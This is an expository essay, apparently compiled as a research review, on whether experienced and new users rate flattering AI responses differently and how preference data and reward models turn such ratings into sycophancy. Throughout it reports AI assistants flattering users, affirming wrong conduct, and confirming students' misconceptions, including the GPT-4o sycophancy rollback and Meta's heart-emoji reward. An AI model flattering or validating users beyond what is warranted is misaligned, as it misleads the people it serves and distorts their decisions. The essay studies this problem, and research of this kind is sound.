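# How new and habitual AI users respond to flattery, and what this means for preference data

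## Flattery, experienced users and preference data

Companies train AI assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude partly on human ratings. People compare or score responses, and training makes the better-rated kind more likely. People tend to rate agreeable responses well, which pushes assistants towards flattery. But raters differ in how often and how long they have used AI assistants, and someone who has read many compliments from a chatbot may rate the next one differently from a first-time user. Researchers have only begun to ask whether experience changes ratings in this way, and how that would affect preference data.

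The Model Spec, in which OpenAI (2025) sets out how its models should behave, gives two example responses to a user who asks for an opinion on a haiku about eating a McRib, fries and a McFlurry in a hotel room. One response only praises the poem, for its vivid image and choice of details. The other also praises it, but suggests adding a sensory detail, such as the warmth of the fries, and mentions that the poem does not follow the traditional 5-7-5 syllable pattern. OpenAI classes the first response as a violation because it does not mention that the poem departs from this pattern.

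Someone new to AI assistants might be delighted by the praise and prefer the flattering response. Someone who has shown the assistant fifty poems, and been told each time how evocative they are, might prefer the frank response, or might have come to count on the compliment and find the frank response cold.

Flattery is praise or validation of the user beyond what the facts or the work warrant. It is one form of sycophancy, the wider tendency of an AI system to agree with, validate or praise the user without good reason. The praise-only haiku response is a mild case, since each compliment may be fair but the response leaves out the poem's faults. Communication scholars have long recognised this pattern. Du, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *Alignment Without Understanding*, point out that flattery often works through exaggeration or selective silence about faults and need not contain a falsehood.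 Older definitions also include a motive, because human flatterers want something in return. An AI system has no such self-interest, so a definition for AI has to be based on the gap between praise and merit.

It can be hard to decide when agreement is warranted. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin et al., 2026) counts agreement with a user's claims, wishes or self-image as sycophantic only when the assistant should have corrected the user, added a caveat or held its ground. Telling a user that a correct proof is correct does not count. Often, though, there is no fact to check. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee et al., 2026) uses the term "social sycophancy" for affirming a user's actions, perspectives and self-image. In its example, a user writes "I think I did something wrong" and the assistant replies that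 they did what was right for them, which contradicts the user's words but still validates the user.

Studies of sycophancy measure quite different things. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026) lists agreement with factual errors, endorsement of a user's conduct in personal conflicts, support for existing political views, and failure to question how a user frames a request for advice. Someone who would immediately notice an assistant agreeing that Nice is the capital of France might still miss inflated praise of their own poem.

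### Noticing, rating and influence

"Sensitivity to flattery" can mean three things that are easy to confuse. Noticing is recognising that a response is flattering, whether or not one likes it. The flattery premium is how much higher people rate a flattering response than a comparable one without flattery. Influence is how the flattery changes what a person believes or does. The haiku's author could recognise the praise as flattery, enjoy it, give the response a thumbs-up and still revise the poem. A less wary author could send the poem to a magazine without revising it.

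Cheng and colleagues measured both how people rated an affirming chatbot and how it influenced them. In one of their three experiments, 800 people discussed a real conflict from their own lives with a chatbot over eight turns. The researchers had instructed the chatbot to treat the person's actions as either justified or unjustified. People who talked to the affirming version judged themselves about 25% more in the right and were about 10% less willing to make amends. The team's preprint, *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025), reports that participants also rated the affirming version's responses 9% higher in quality. Participants' written impressions called the affirming chatbot "objective" or "fair" about as often as the other one. This is only indirect evidence of whether they noticed the flattery, since it comes from word choice in open reflections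 rather than a question about flattery. Because one chatbot sided with the user and the other blamed the user, the gap in ratings combines people's liking for affirmation with their dislike of blame.

People do not always dislike flattery when they notice it. For *The Social Sycophancy Scale*, Rehani, Oldemburgo de Mello and colleagues (2026) had 877 people across three samples read conversations between a chatbot and someone else, and used their judgments to build an eight-item questionnaire. The items fell into three groups: uncritical agreement, obsequiousness and excitement. Obsequiousness, which includes the item "Showed excessive flattery", was associated with unfavourable impressions of the chatbot. Excitement was associated with favourable ones, and uncritical agreement had no clear association in either direction. A gushing response can therefore make a better impression through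 its enthusiasm and a worse one through its visible flattery. However, Du and colleagues cite earlier experiments in which praise from a computer raised people's evaluations even when they recognised it as insincere. The findings may conflict partly because Rehani's participants read flattery meant for someone else, which is easier to find distasteful.

The size of the premium also depends on what the flattering response is compared with. In *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, Naveed and Fain (2026) gave people one of four versions of the same model, either to discuss policy questions (200 participants) or to get feedback on emails they had drafted (198 participants). Participants found the version told to put accuracy first less respectful and less satisfying than the other three, but the two versions told to be sycophantic did not score significantly higher than the model's default. The default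 was already agreeable. On one benchmark, it matched the user's stated view 71.7% of the time, against 54.8% for the accuracy-first version and 89.5% for the most sycophantic one. People may rate an assistant lower for withholding the usual validation, but not much higher for adding more. Despite the differences in ratings, Naveed and Fain found no significant difference between the versions in how often people changed their opinions or in the quality of the final emails.

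### What counts as experience

Experience, like sensitivity, can mean several things: how often someone uses AI, how many months or years they have used it, how much they know about it, or how many sessions they have had with one particular assistant. A student who started using chatbots last month and now uses one every hour scores high on frequency and low on length of use. A programmer may understand how companies train assistants but rarely use chatbots, and a person who switches products every few weeks may never get used to how any of them responds. The most relevant definition of a habitual user here is someone who uses AI assistants often and has done so for some time.

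Studies rarely record all of this. Cheng and colleagues measured AI knowledge by counting how many AI models a participant had heard of, and AI use by its frequency and the range of models used. Someone could score well on the knowledge measure by reading the news, and neither measure captures how long a person has used AI. The right measure depends on how experience might change people's response to flattery. If they tire of praise, the number of compliments they have received should matter, but if they learn to recognise flattery, knowledge might matter as much as exposure.

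It also matters how a study brings experience into its analysis. Write F = 1 for a flattering response and F = 0 for a frank one, and let E stand for experience on whichever measure the study uses. A simple model of ratings is then

rating = a + bF + cE + d(F × E).

The coefficient b is the flattery premium of a person with no experience, and c captures any tendency of experienced people to rate everything higher or lower. The coefficient d is the change in the premium with each unit of experience. If d differs from zero, E is a moderator, a trait that changes the size of an effect. Cheng and colleagues write that their effects persisted after controlling for prior familiarity with AI, which establishes that the premium does not vanish once c is in the model. Whether newcomers and habitual users have the same premium remains an open question that only a test of d can address.

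### From a rating to a trained model

Preference data are records of which responses people preferred or approved of, and developers use them to train or evaluate AI systems. A rater is anyone whose judgment enters these records, whether a paid annotator or an ordinary user. The judgments come in two main forms. In a paired comparison, the rater sees two responses to the same request and picks one. With a thumbs-up or thumbs-down, the rater judges a single response on its own.

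Developers cannot ask a person about every response a model produces during training, so they build a reward model, a second model that they train on preference data to predict human approval. It assigns each response a score, r. For paired comparisons the usual link between scores and choices is the Bradley–Terry model:

P(A preferred to B) = 1/(1 + exp(−(r_A − r_B))).

Suppose the flattering haiku response, A, has a score of 1.4 and the frank one, B, a score of 1.0. The difference is 0.4, and the formula gives 1/(1 + exp(−0.4)), or about 0.60. The model therefore predicts that about 60 of 100 raters would choose the flattery. Scores of 11.4 and 11.0 would give the same prediction, because the formula uses only the difference.

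In training, the developer runs this calculation in reverse, starting from recorded choices and adjusting the scores until the predictions fit. Each vote for A raises the score difference in proportion to how unexpected the vote was, here 0.40, and each vote for B lowers it in proportion to 0.60. With 60 votes for A and 40 for B, these changes cancel and the scores settle. The reward model learns a single number for the difference, which is the same whether or not the 60 were newcomers and the 40 habitual users.

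In the last step, optimisation, the model writes responses to a prompt, reward signals score them, and the developer updates the model to make higher-scoring responses more likely. A simpler method, best-of-N sampling, generates several responses and keeps the one with the highest score. Both methods can exaggerate a modest preference. If the two haiku responses are the only candidates, best-of-N picks the flattering one every time, even though 40 of 100 raters preferred the other. In practice, developers reduce this effect by combining several reward signals and penalising the model for drifting far from its starting point.

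Single reactions are used in much the same way. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes how Meta trained its chatbot using the heart emoji that users can attach to a response. Only about one message in a thousand receives a heart. The team assembled a million examples, raised the share with hearts to 10%, and trained a reward model to estimate the probability of a heart. They then combined this estimate with scores for helpfulness and safety, giving it a small weight in one version and a larger weight in another. In a live test, the first version received 9.7% more hearts than the baseline and the second 28% more. Responses became more cheerful, with more exclamation marks. The second version also began saying goodbye when there was no reason to, because users often leave a heart at the end of a conversation. Although cheerfulness is not the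 same as flattery, the two are related, and the case shows how a rare reaction from a small, self-selected group of users can change how an assistant talks to everyone.

In April 2025, an update to OpenAI's GPT-4o model made ChatGPT so sycophantic that the company withdrew it within days. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update had added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The company believes that this and other changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. The small group of users who tried the update before its release seemed to like it, while some of OpenAI's expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off. These testers were professionals who knew the Model Spec and its explicit rule against sycophancy well, so their unease may owe more to that training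 than to long use. In an earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI conceded that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and had not fully accounted for how users' interactions with ChatGPT evolve over time.

By 2023, researchers already suspected that preference ratings rewarded sycophancy. In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) had GPT-4 describe 15,000 pairs of responses, taken from a public dataset of the AI company Anthropic, in terms of 23 features. They then estimated how much each feature raised the chance that a rater would choose a response. Matching the user's beliefs, biases and preferences was consistently among the most predictive features, although no single feature shifted the probability by more than about 6%. Raters also favoured truthful responses. Optimising against Anthropic's own reward model increased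 some forms of sycophancy and reduced others.

Later work suggests the effect is smaller. Bhattacharjee and colleagues, at Meta, graded how far responses in three preference datasets validated the user. In the dataset that Sharma's team had used, the preferred response was the more validating one in 35.5% of pairs and the less validating one in 24.9%, a gap of 10.6 percentage points; the rest were ties. The gap was 8.6 points in Chatbot Arena, where members of the public vote on responses, and 1.5 points in Community Alignment, which draws annotators from five countries. Much of the gap came from cases where agreement was appropriate. When users made invalid moral or interpersonal claims, Chatbot Arena voters favoured the more validating response by 23.4 points, while Community Alignment annotators favoured the less validating one by 2.3. Bhattacharjee and colleagues conclude that the measured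 preference depends partly on who is asked and how. Raters may differ in their experience with AI, but neither team sorted them by it. Bhattacharjee's team sorted cases by the user's claim, openness and stakes, and Sharma's team sorted them by features of the responses.

### Four ways experience could change ratings

Experience could affect ratings in four ways, not all in the same direction. The table gives the simplest prediction for each, comparing habitual users with newcomers.

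| Effect of experience | Rating of flattering response | Rating of frank response | Flattery premium |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fading response | Falls | Little change | Shrinks |
| Rising expectation | Falls | Falls | Stays or grows |
| Better detection | Falls, if users dislike what they detect | Little change or a rise | Shrinks, may reverse |
| Departure of those who dislike flattery | Average rises | Average falls | Grows |

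A fading response would be habituation, a decline in response to a repeated stimulus that is not due to sensory adaptation or fatigue. The fiftieth "evocative" gives less pleasure than the first. If that is all that happens, deserved compliments should lose their force along with undeserved ones, because the user has tired of praise in general. A user who has learned to spot flattery should instead discount empty compliments but still value earned ones. Whether detection lowers ratings at all depends on how people feel about flattery once they notice it, and the evidence on this from Rehani's bystanders conflicts with that from the older computer experiments.

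Rising expectation is the easiest of the four to overlook. A user's expectation is the amount of praise they have come to treat as normal and judge new responses against. Suppose a flattering response contains 8 units of praise and a frank one 3, and that satisfaction equals praise minus expectation. A newcomer who expects 2 units rates the flattering response +6 and the frank one +1, while a habitual user who expects 8 rates them 0 and −5. The habitual user is less pleased by both, but the difference is 5 for each person, so paired comparisons, which record only differences, would look identical. Thumbs ratings would not, since the habitual user has a new reason to mark the frank response down. If a shortfall displeases users twice as much as a surplus pleases them, the habitual user's −5 becomes −10 and the difference doubles to 10, so people who no longer enjoy flattery could show the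 strongest preference for it in the data.

The average preference for flattery can rise without anyone's taste changing if users who dislike flattery are more likely to leave. Imagine 100 newcomers, of whom 60 rate flattery one point above frankness and 40 rate it one point below, for an average premium of 0.2. Over the following months, 6 of the 60 and 20 of the 40 stop using the assistant. Among the 74 who remain, the average premium is 0.46. Han and colleagues offer some support for the idea that dissatisfied users are more likely to leave. Among new users of Meta's chatbot, each 10-point increase in the share of thumbs-down ratings on the first day was associated with 7% lower odds of still being active in the second week, and the same increase in thumbs-up ratings with 5% higher odds. These are correlations, and a thumbs-down can mean many things besides distaste for flattery.

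Several of these effects could occur in the same population. Fading would lower the premium among habitual users while departure raised it, so a survey that compared newcomers with habitual users on a single day might find no difference between them. A study would have to follow the same people from their first weeks onward and record who quits to distinguish the two effects.

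## Do frequent users respond differently from newcomers?

In *Silicon sycophants*, Fogg and Nass (1997) had 41 people work on a task with a computer that gave each of them sincere praise, flattery or generic feedback. People in the flattery group knew that the praise did not depend on how well they had done. Compared with people who got generic feedback, they still reported a better mood, thought they had performed better, and rated the interaction and the computer more favourably. Their responses resembled those of people who had received sincere praise.

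With 41 people, each group had about 14. Comparing two groups of that size reliably detects a difference only if it is about one standard deviation (the typical spread of ratings between people) or more, so the measured advantage of flattery over generic feedback was probably either large or inflated by chance. The finding that flattery and sincere praise had similar effects is weaker evidence, because people may have discounted the empty praise a little without the experiment detecting it. Fogg and Nass compared kinds of feedback rather than kinds of user, so their results don't show who is most susceptible.

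Flattery may work on habitual users as well as newcomers. In *The Media Equation*, Reeves and Nass (1996) argue that people in general respond socially to computers and other media, as they would to other people. They reject the common view that novices confuse media with real life because they lack experience, much as children do because they are young. Johnson and Gardner (2007) report in *The Media Equation and team formation* that most participants in experiments on this theory were experienced computer users with a university-level education. In debriefings, these participants insisted that they would never respond socially to a computer, although they had just done so. Habitual users who sincerely say that flattery does not work on them may be wrong in the same way.

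### Experienced computer users and praise

Johnson, Gardner and Wiles (2004), in *Experience as a moderator of the media equation*, found that experienced computer users, but not inexperienced ones, reacted to a computer's flattery as people react to flattery from other people. Experienced users tended to believe that what the computer said was true, felt better after the flattery and judged the computer's performance more favourably. The last of these effects is the closest to a flattery premium. Most of the computer users the researchers surveyed informally had expected experienced people to see a computer as a tool and so be less likely to treat it as a person.

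Johnson and Gardner explain the result by "mindlessness", a state in which people act on autopilot and respond to a few cues while overlooking others. Tasks need less conscious attention with practice, so an experienced user at a familiar machine may respond to its humanlike cues, such as its use of words, without considering that no person is behind them. If this is right, experience can raise the flattery premium even when no users have left or come to expect more praise. This effect would work against any skill at detecting flattery that users gain over the same period. The explanation is still a conjecture, and Johnson and Gardner call for a direct test. It also has to account for Fogg and Nass's participants, who enjoyed the praise even though they knew it was empty. Perhaps they weren't thinking about that when they read the compliment.

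Finding an effect in one group but not in another is weaker evidence of a difference than it seems. Suppose flattery raises ratings by 0.5 standard deviations among experienced users and by 0.3 among inexperienced ones, and each estimate has a standard error of 0.2. Only the first effect is significant by the usual test. But the difference between the effects is 0.2, with a standard error of 0.28, so the two groups could easily respond the same way. To show that experience matters, researchers have to test the difference itself, which is coefficient d in the earlier model of ratings.

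Johnson and Gardner ran into this problem in a later experiment on teams, which used the same kind of comparison but did not involve flattery. Sixty students at the University of Queensland, with an average age of 19.8, did two tasks on a computer. They rated how well six words, such as "intriguing", described a passage from a novel, and they ranked 12 items by their importance for surviving in a desert. The computer then offered its own answers, supposedly from a neural network. It actually produced them by shifting each student's answers by a fixed rule, so that it disagreed with everyone to the same degree. The students could then revise their answers. Some worked alone, while others belonged to a team of people or to a team that included the computers.

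Johnson and Gardner measured experience with one question, answered on a nine-point scale: "In general, how experienced are you with computers?" The 28 students who chose 7 or higher counted as experienced and the other 32 as inexperienced, including any who chose 6, which is above the middle of the scale. The published counts for the three conditions are 25, 19 and 17, which add up to 61 rather than 60. Splitting each condition by experience leaves about ten people per group.

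Johnson and Gardner (2005), in *Effects of Team-Based Computer Interaction*, found that being on a team made no significant difference to anything they measured across the whole sample. When they split the students by experience, it made a significant difference among experienced students but still none among inexperienced ones. Experienced students rated the quality of the computer's information at 6.1 on average when they worked alone and 4.6 when the computer was a teammate. Inexperienced students rated it at 5.5 and 6.0 respectively. The ratings were therefore 1.5 points lower with a computer teammate in one group and 0.5 higher in the other. This 2.0-point gap is large, but Johnson and Gardner analysed the two groups separately and did not report a test of it.

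Johnson and Gardner had predicted that experienced students would react more strongly to the computer, and favourably. Instead, these students rated it lower and moved away from its suggestions. Johnson and Gardner then suggested the "black sheep effect" as an explanation, in which groups are especially harsh on a member who does not fit. On this reading, warmth and coldness towards a computer both count as treating it like a person. The experiment therefore suggests, at most, that experienced users react more strongly to a computer's social role, and it gives no reason to expect higher ratings from them.

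Ordinary software also seldom complimented anyone then, so even a student with ten years of computing experience had probably read very little praise from a machine. These experiments offer evidence on whether familiarity with a technology changes how people respond to flattery, but not on how people respond after hundreds of compliments, as habitual chatbot users do.

### Frequency of use in the chatbot studies

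The three experiments by Cheng and colleagues were much larger, with 2,405 participants in the United States. One was the live chat about a real conflict. In the other two, 1,605 people imagined themselves in someone else's dispute, taken from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they are in the wrong. In one dispute, a man announces his wife's pregnancy at a family Christmas, three weeks after his sister-in-law's miscarriage. The forum had judged the person who posted to be in the wrong in every case. Participants read a reply that either took that person's side or agreed with the forum.

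In the published version, people rated the affirming responses about 9 to 15% higher in quality. On a seven-point scale, the difference was 0.46 points in the live chat and 0.64 and 0.90 in the two imagined disputes. In the live chat and the first imagined dispute, people who received affirmation also trusted the chatbot more, rating it 6 to 8% higher on capability and reliability and 6 to 9% higher on integrity. They also rated their likelihood of using it again for similar questions 13% higher.

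In one of the experiments, the researchers told half the participants that a person had written the reply and the other half that an AI system had, though the text was the same. People who thought it came from an AI system rated its quality 0.64 points lower and trusted it less, but affirmation shifted their view of the dispute about as much as it shifted other participants' views. If experience mainly makes people more sceptical of AI, it could lower all their ratings without protecting them from flattery.

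Cheng and colleagues also tested whether the effect of affirmation on quality ratings, trust and intention to return varied with demographics, personality, attitudes to AI, knowledge of AI or use of AI. None of these significantly moderated the effect.

Cheng and colleagues' preprint lists every interaction that passed the 5% threshold before correction for the number of tests. Only one involves AI use: in an imagined dispute, affirmation reduced willingness to make amends less among heavier users (an interaction of 0.29, p = 0.02). This result concerns influence rather than ratings, and it is probably due to chance. The published values imply 22 tests for that outcome, of which about one should pass at 5% by chance. This was the third-smallest p-value, so the correction multiplies it by 22/3, giving 0.16. The interaction did not recur in the live chat. No interaction with AI use passed the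 threshold for quality, trust or intention to return, even before correction.

General leniency or severity, the coefficient c, is a separate matter. In the same imagined dispute, people who had used more AI models reported slightly less trust and less intention to return, by about 0.15 points for each additional model, after the researchers adjusted for attitudes to AI and other traits. This pattern did not recur in the live chat. Attitudes had a clearer influence. People who felt positively about AI gave higher ratings overall. In the imagined dispute, affirmation also did more to convince them that they were in the right, but this effect did not recur in the live chat. Habitual users probably like AI more than others do, so in a study that measured only use, an effect of attitude could look like an effect of experience.

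These results are also hard to read as a comparison between newcomers and habitual users, because the samples seem to have contained very few newcomers. Cheng and colleagues recruited through Prolific, a website for paid online studies. Their regressions compare four frequencies of AI use, from every few months to daily, with a baseline category, presumably people who never use it. In the live chat, the standard errors of these comparisons for response quality are about 0.45 points, compared with 0.09 for the effect of sycophancy. Standard errors that large imply a baseline of roughly ten people out of 800. The test therefore mostly compared more frequent users with less frequent ones, some of whom may have been using chatbots for years.

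If nearly everyone in the sample already used AI, then the higher ratings for affirmation that Cheng and colleagues measured came mainly from existing users. Some familiarity with chatbots evidently does not stop people from favoring affirmation, at least when the alternative is blame.

The comparison between frequent users and newcomers also depends on which response flattery is rated against. If the other response is critical, frequent users might enjoy affirmation less than newcomers but resent criticism more, which could leave the gap between the ratings the same for both groups. The researchers found it hard to create a neutral response, because participants often read neutral replies as siding with them.

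The second study in *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* had a better baseline. In this study, 391 people described a personal situation on which they wanted advice and discussed it with either a sycophantic chatbot or a neutral one. The researchers ran each of the neutral chatbot's responses through the model again to remove validating language. Participants then rated the support they had received. The sycophantic chatbot scored 0.73 standard deviations higher on esteem support (validation and recognition of a person's strengths), 0.54 higher on emotional support, and 0.39 higher on giving people certainty about what to do next. The difference for practical information and new perspectives was 0.07 and not significant. The sycophantic chatbot's effect on ratings did not depend on how often participants used AI.

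Ratings of support only roughly measure the flattery premium, though, because someone who finds compliments tiresome can still report accurately that the chatbot offered plenty of validation. The result may mean that frequent and infrequent users both recognised the validation, without showing whether they valued it equally. Cheng and colleagues asked about overall quality, which is closer to what raters judge when they choose between two responses.

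### How large a difference could these studies have missed?

When a study finds no significant difference between two groups, there may be no difference, or the study may have been too small to detect one. A simple calculation gives a rough idea of how large the study would need to be.

Take N people, half of them newcomers and half habitual users. Half of each group rates a flattering response and the other half a frank one, which makes four cells of N/4 people. If ratings have a standard deviation of 1, the variance of each cell's average is 4/N. The difference in premium between the groups is

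(habitual, flattering − habitual, frank) − (newcomer, flattering − newcomer, frank).

This expression combines four averages, each with variance 4/N, so its variance is 16/N and its standard error is 4/√N. The overall premium compares only two halves of the sample, so its standard error is half as large, at 2/√N. An effect has to be about 2.8 standard errors to have an 80% chance of being detected at the 5% level.

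| Sample | N | Standard error of group difference | Smallest difference detected with 80% power |
|---|---|---|---|
| Team study, Johnson and Gardner | 60 | 0.52 SD | 1.45 SD |
| Support ratings, *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* | 391 | 0.20 SD | 0.57 SD |
| Live chat, Cheng and colleagues | 800 | 0.14 SD | 0.40 SD |
| All three experiments, Cheng and colleagues | 2,405 | 0.08 SD | 0.23 SD |
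| Hypothetical study | 3,136 | 0.07 SD | 0.20 SD |

The figure for the team study is generous because the study had three conditions rather than two. If experience is measured continuously instead of by splitting people into two groups, the calculation gives roughly the same figures for the difference between people one standard deviation above the average and people one standard deviation below it.

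In the live chat, the premium was 0.46 points. Its confidence interval implies that ratings had a standard deviation of about 1.4 points, so the premium was about 0.33 standard deviations. The smallest group difference that the experiment could reliably detect was 0.40 standard deviations, which is larger than the whole premium. Suppose the premium halves with experience, from 0.44 among newcomers to 0.22 among habitual users, which gives the observed average of 0.33. An experiment with 800 people would detect that difference about one time in three, or about one time in fifteen after a correction for some 21 tests, as in the live chat.

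If the groups were equal in size and habitual users had no premium at all, newcomers would need a premium of about 0.65 to produce the same average. The live chat would almost certainly have detected that difference, even after the correction. The null result is therefore evidence against the premium disappearing with frequent use, but hardly any evidence against it halving. The support study had a better chance of detecting a halving in ratings of esteem support, about two in three, because the overall effect was much larger, although the sample was smaller.

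These figures are optimistic because they assume two groups of equal size. If a share p of the sample are newcomers, the standard error becomes 2√(1/p + 1/(1−p))/√N. With 80 newcomers among 800 people, the smallest detectable difference rises from 0.40 to 0.66. Errors in measuring experience also hide differences. If a questionnaire misclassifies a fifth of each group, a true difference of 0.40 appears as 0.24 in the data.

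If the premium were lower among habitual users than newcomers by half its average size, detecting that difference would take about 16 times as many people as detecting the average premium, because the difference is half as large and its standard error is twice as large when each group makes up half the sample. For a premium of 0.33 standard deviations, this means about 4,600 people instead of 290. Showing convincingly that the two groups respond the same would take even more. Researchers would have to choose a difference too small to matter, say 0.1 standard deviations in either direction, and show that the estimate and its margin of error lie within that range. Even if the true difference were zero, a study would need about 13,700 people for an 80% chance of success.

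An easier step would be to combine existing data. Cheng and colleagues' three experiments all asked about response quality, so a pooled analysis could detect a difference of about 0.23, close to half the live-chat premium. Published estimates of d with confidence intervals would also be more useful than the statement that no moderator was significant, because they would show which differences remain possible.

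### People who stop using chatbots

In the chatbot experiments, researchers decided at random who received flattery, so they can attribute the difference in ratings to the flattery. But even with a larger sample, they couldn't attribute a difference between frequent users and newcomers to AI use in the same way, because people chose how much to use AI, and how they felt about flattery may have affected their choice.

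If people who dislike flattery are more likely to quit, the habitual users who remain are survivors, in the statistical sense, and comparing them with newcomers mixes several differences. Let H be the average premium of today's habitual users and S the premium that the same people had when they began. Let A be the starting premium of everyone who began when they did, including those who later quit, and N the premium of today's newcomers. The difference that a survey observes is then

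H − N = (H − S) + (S − A) + (A − N).

Only H − S measures change in the people who stayed. S − A arises because the others left, and A − N compares people who took up chatbots at different times. Suppose earlier and current newcomers both have a premium of 0.30 (A = N = 0.30), and the people who stayed began at 0.42 (S) but have since fallen to 0.30 (H). The survey would then show no difference between habitual users and newcomers, even though the habitual users have lost more than a quarter of their original preference for flattery.

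There is some reason to expect this kind of selection. Cheng and colleagues tested 11 leading models and found that they affirmed users' actions 49% more often than people did. The models sided with the user in 51% of the disputes in which the Reddit forum had found the user in the wrong. Someone who dislikes unearned affirmation would therefore have met it in most of the available products. Participants were also more willing to return to the affirming chatbot, which fits the idea that people who enjoy affirmation use these systems more. But they only stated an intention, and did so after a single session. We don't know how many people give up chatbots because of flattery rather than wrong answers, cost or lack of need.

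The direction of the bias depends on the product. An assistant that criticised people freely would tend to lose those who wanted praise, so its habitual users would look unusually fond of frank feedback. A researcher comparing the users of two products could then conclude that one had taught people to dislike flattery, when it had only attracted or kept people who already did.

When a study measures experience by frequency of use, as both chatbot studies did, it counts people who have given up or cut back as infrequent users, alongside people who have only just started. If 70% of the infrequent group are newcomers with a premium of 0.30 and 30% are former regulars with a premium of −0.10, meaning that they slightly prefer frankness, the group's average is 0.18. Frequent users whose premium has fallen from 0.42 to 0.30 would still seem fonder of flattery than this group, and a researcher might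 conclude that regular use increases the taste for flattery, even though that taste declined among those who stayed.

Liking flattery can also lead people to use chatbots more often, including people who never consider quitting. Someone who enjoys hearing that their plan is excellent may open the app five times a day, while someone indifferent to praise may open it only when they need a recipe. Controlling for age, personality and attitudes to AI removes some of this difference, but none of the questionnaires in these studies covered how much people had liked flattery before they first used a chatbot.

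People who began at different times may differ too. The first people to use chatbots were probably keener on technology than those who started later, and they formed their habits with models that companies have since replaced. The experienced computer users studied by Johnson and colleagues may also have differed from less experienced users to begin with. People who enjoyed using computers would have gained more experience, and they may have been readier to enjoy whatever the computer told them, even though few people can have stopped using computers in 2004 because they disliked the compliments.

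Surveys could easily ask people when they started using AI assistants, how often they use them now and whether they have ever stopped or cut back. The answers would help separate newcomers from former regulars. It would take more work to randomly assign people to weeks of conversation with a more or less flattering chatbot, as the team behind the support ratings did in a three-week trial. Random assignment makes the groups alike at the start, including in their attitudes to flattery, although people can still drop out later.

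## Does experience make flattery easier to notice?

A habitual user who rarely calls a response flattering may no longer see the difference between flattery and fair praise, or may see it as clearly as ever but want stronger evidence before calling it flattery. Counting how often people report flattery cannot distinguish these possibilities, because the count depends on both perception and caution. Psychologists use signal detection theory to separate the two.

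### Perception and caution

The method needs a set of responses that the researcher has already sorted into flattering and frank. When a person calls a flattering response flattering, that is a hit. When they say the same of a frank response, that is a false alarm. H is the hit rate, the share of flattering responses that the person identifies, and F is the false alarm rate, the share of frank responses that they wrongly suspect. The theory assumes that every response leaves an impression of flattery, that flattering responses leave a stronger one on average, and that the person reports flattery whenever the impression passes some threshold. If the impressions from each kind of response follow a bell curve with the same spread, two numbers describe the person:

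d' = z(H) − z(F)

c = −[z(H) + z(F)]/2

Here z converts a proportion into the point on the standard bell curve that has that proportion of the curve below it, so z(0.50) is 0 and z(0.70) is 0.52. Discrimination, d', is the distance in standard deviations between the average impressions that flattering and frank responses leave. If d' is zero, the person cannot tell them apart. The criterion, c, is the position of the person's threshold for calling a response flattery, relative to the midpoint between those averages. A positive c means that the person is reluctant to call anything flattery.

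Imagine three people who each judge 50 flattering and 50 frank responses. Ana is a newcomer, while Ben and Carla are habitual users.

| Person | H | F | Reports of flattery | d' | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 0.70 | 0.30 | 50 | 1.05 | 0 |
| Ben | 0.50 | 0.14 | 32 | 1.08 | 0.54 |
| Carla | 0.40 | 0.24 | 32 | 0.45 | 0.48 |

Ben misses half of the flattery and reports it far less often than Ana, but he can tell flattery from non-flattery as well as she can. He is more cautious, so he catches less of it but also avoids most of the false alarms she makes. Carla makes as many reports as Ben, but 12 of her 32 are wrong, compared with 7 of his. Someone who only counted reports would conclude that both had stopped noticing flattery, although only Carla has lost much of the ability to recognise it. Ben may have come to regard an opening compliment as ordinary politeness. If both were asked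 to be more alert, Ben would find more of the flattery but also make more false alarms, while Carla would mostly add false alarms.

Researchers would need to measure H and F for both newcomers and habitual users to find out whether experience makes people more like Ben or more like Carla. Existing studies address the question less directly.

### Noticing sycophancy in one's own conversations

In *Invisible Saboteurs*, Bo, Kazemitabaar and colleagues (2025) asked 24 undergraduates to fix two machine-learning programs, one for predicting income and one for predicting wine quality, each with four planted errors. Every student worked on one program with a highly sycophantic chatbot and on the other with a less sycophantic one, for 10 to 15 minutes each. The researchers varied the order and which chatbot went with which program. Both chatbots ran on the same model and received a list of the student's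 likely misconceptions, which another model had inferred from the conversation. The highly sycophantic chatbot was told to affirm the student's beliefs, even flawed ones, and never to correct them. The other had no such instructions and usually corrected mistaken beliefs.

With the less sycophantic chatbot, students closed 49% of the gap between the faulty program's score and that of a fully repaired one. With the sycophantic chatbot, they closed 5%, which was not significantly better than no improvement. Students brought misconceptions to both chatbots and followed their advice at similar rates, but the sycophantic one confirmed the misconceptions much more often. One student asked the sycophantic chatbot about an irrelevant fix, received code for it, and then spent several turns trying to get the code to run.

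After both sessions, the researchers asked the students whether they had noticed any differences between the chatbots. Seven of the 24 described something related to sycophancy, such as agreeableness or a lack of alternative ideas. Five mentioned other differences, such as formatting or depth of explanation, and twelve noticed none. In questionnaires, the students rated the two chatbots about equally for helpfulness, reliability and enjoyment, but said the less sycophantic one had helped them more in considering alternative ideas. They had therefore perceived part of the difference without identifying its cause.

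Many students blamed themselves. One thought the sycophantic chatbot had offered no alternatives because they had not asked open-ended questions. Another, who attributed their poor results with it to asking uninformed questions, also said of everyday chatbots that "the agreement makes me take things with a grain of salt". Someone can therefore know that chatbots agree too readily, distrust them for it, and still not suspect it in a particular conversation. Twelve of the 24 students, when asked, described everyday chatbots that gave inconsistent answers to agree with them. Only four of those twelve had identified sycophancy in the experiment, compared with three of the other twelve.

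Seven students, 29% of the sample, identified sycophancy. This is not a hit rate in the signal detection sense, because no student compared two equally frank chatbots, so none could raise a false alarm. Some of the others may have been cautious, like Ben, rather than unable to notice a difference, like Carla. Many said at first that they had seen no difference, then listed several when the interviewer pressed them, and explained that they had not had enough evidence to be sure.

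Although the students were new to machine learning, fifteen used chatbots daily, six weekly and only three infrequently. Frequent use evidently did not make sycophancy obvious to them, at least in a subject they were still learning. One student said that wrong information is easy to identify for someone who knows the field, which suggests that knowledge of the subject may matter more than knowledge of chatbots.

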